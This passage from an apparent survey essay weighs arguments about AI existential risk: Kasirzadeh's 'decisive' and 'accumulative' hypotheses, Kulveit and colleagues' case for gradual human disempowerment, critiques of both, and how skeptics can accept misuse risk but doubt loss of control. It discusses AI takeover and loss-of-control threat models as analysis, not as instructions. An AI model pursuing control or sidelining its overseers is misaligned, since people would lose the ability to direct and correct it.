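Both arguments so far lead to loss of control only if AI systems have harmful aims of their own. A different argument is that enough of the harms Gebru, Bender and Marcus already describe could together permanently damage civilization. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The *decisive* hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

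Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes such a collapse in a scenario set in 2040, in which no AI system has to seek power. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made it hard to believe anything, governments watch everyone, and criminals can attack through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. People no longer trust their governments or the news, so nobody can organize a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

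Kasirzadeh connects harms that people usually study separately. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he considered less of a threat to humanity's existence. Kasirzadeh rejects such a sharp division because, in her account, discrimination, surveillance and false information could leave a society less able to survive a larger shock.

The weak point is the claim that society couldn't recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered from it. Connections between countries can also help recovery, since a country with working factories can supply one without them. Kasirzadeh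 presents the scenario as a thought experiment, gives no probability for it, and proposes computer simulations to develop the hypothesis.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to think a loss could be permanent. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a woman with coffee because she pays for it, and she can pay because somebody needs her work. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to pay for labor. If AI did that labor, most of the money would by default stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

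Governments could change in the same way. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for its police and army, would depend on its citizens even less. People might still vote while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out their decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition among companies and countries to drive this, much as Max Tegmark had argued before the Munk Debate. Attempts to repair one part of society can weaken another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on their work. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy,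 which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

People as a whole could lose the ability to direct the economy or the state even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems is not enough. They accept that people might stay rich for a long time, but think that permanently losing influence would be an enormous loss even if people lived comfortably. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford to live.

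A skeptic can avoid this conclusion by doubting that AI will replace most human work, as Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor do. If they are right, a strike by nurses or soldiers would still matter. The conclusion depends on AI being able to do nearly everything and on companies being willing to let it, though not on AI having hostile aims.

It also needs technological progress to continue while society changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for both assuming that this progress is uninterrupted. The assumption is doubtful in a world like the one Kasirzadeh describes, since advanced chip factories need steady power, foreign suppliers and peace. A crisis severe enough to wreck society could stop AI from improving, and might make human work valuable again.

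### Is a slow loss still an existential risk?

Someone who fears extinction might tell Gebru that she already believes in existential risk from AI because she thinks AI is eroding democracy. Gebru could reply that this changes the meaning of "existential risk". Swoboda and colleagues recommend using the term mainly for human extinction, since the public argument about AI is mostly about that. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped make the term well known, uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event rather than many bad events added together.

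The broader meaning isn't new, though. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in 2002 Nick Bostrom already counted a slow erosion of humanity's potential or values as an existential risk. Like a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control could end in extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, though this is one person's judgment.

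The objection works better against the inference. Evidence that damp will ruin a house in thirty years is a reason to repair the roof, but it isn't evidence that the house will burn down. Kasirzadeh's own proposals reflect this difference. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against a sudden takeover. For accumulating harms, she recommends many regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find. Gebru could support the second proposal and still consider a robot uprising a fantasy.

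### What a skeptic can consistently believe

A person who accepts that AI could help someone kill millions must also accept that a system able to do the same work alone would be extremely dangerous if it had the wrong aims. But they don't have to believe that such a system will exist soon, or that it will have those aims. Bengio's formula assigns separate probabilities to misuse and misalignment, and a skeptic can learn little about how training shapes an agent's goals from evidence about terrorists.

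Accepting misuse makes some reasons for dismissing loss of control harder to use. A skeptic can't say that AI will stay too feeble to do serious damage and also warn that it will soon let one person shut down a country's power grid. Skeptics who fear misuse because training fails to keep models within limits will also find it hard to trust that training to restrain agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that no AI company has managed to prevent misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts. When a model gives a criminal forbidden advice, its developers have failed to make it behave as they wanted, even though its obedience to the criminal doesn't show that it has aims of its own.

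A skeptic can therefore consistently accept the risk of misuse and reject the risk of losing control of AI, if they have a separate reason to expect AI to stay under human direction. Ng and Mitchell see AI as a tool, and LeCun is confident in guardrails, but both reasons are weaker for the agents that companies now sell. Kapoor and Narayanan's position is stronger because they deny only that a loss of control is likely to be catastrophic. To persuade them otherwise, someone would have to show that agents will become too capable for people to contain, and this doesn't follow from any danger posed by terrorists or dictators.
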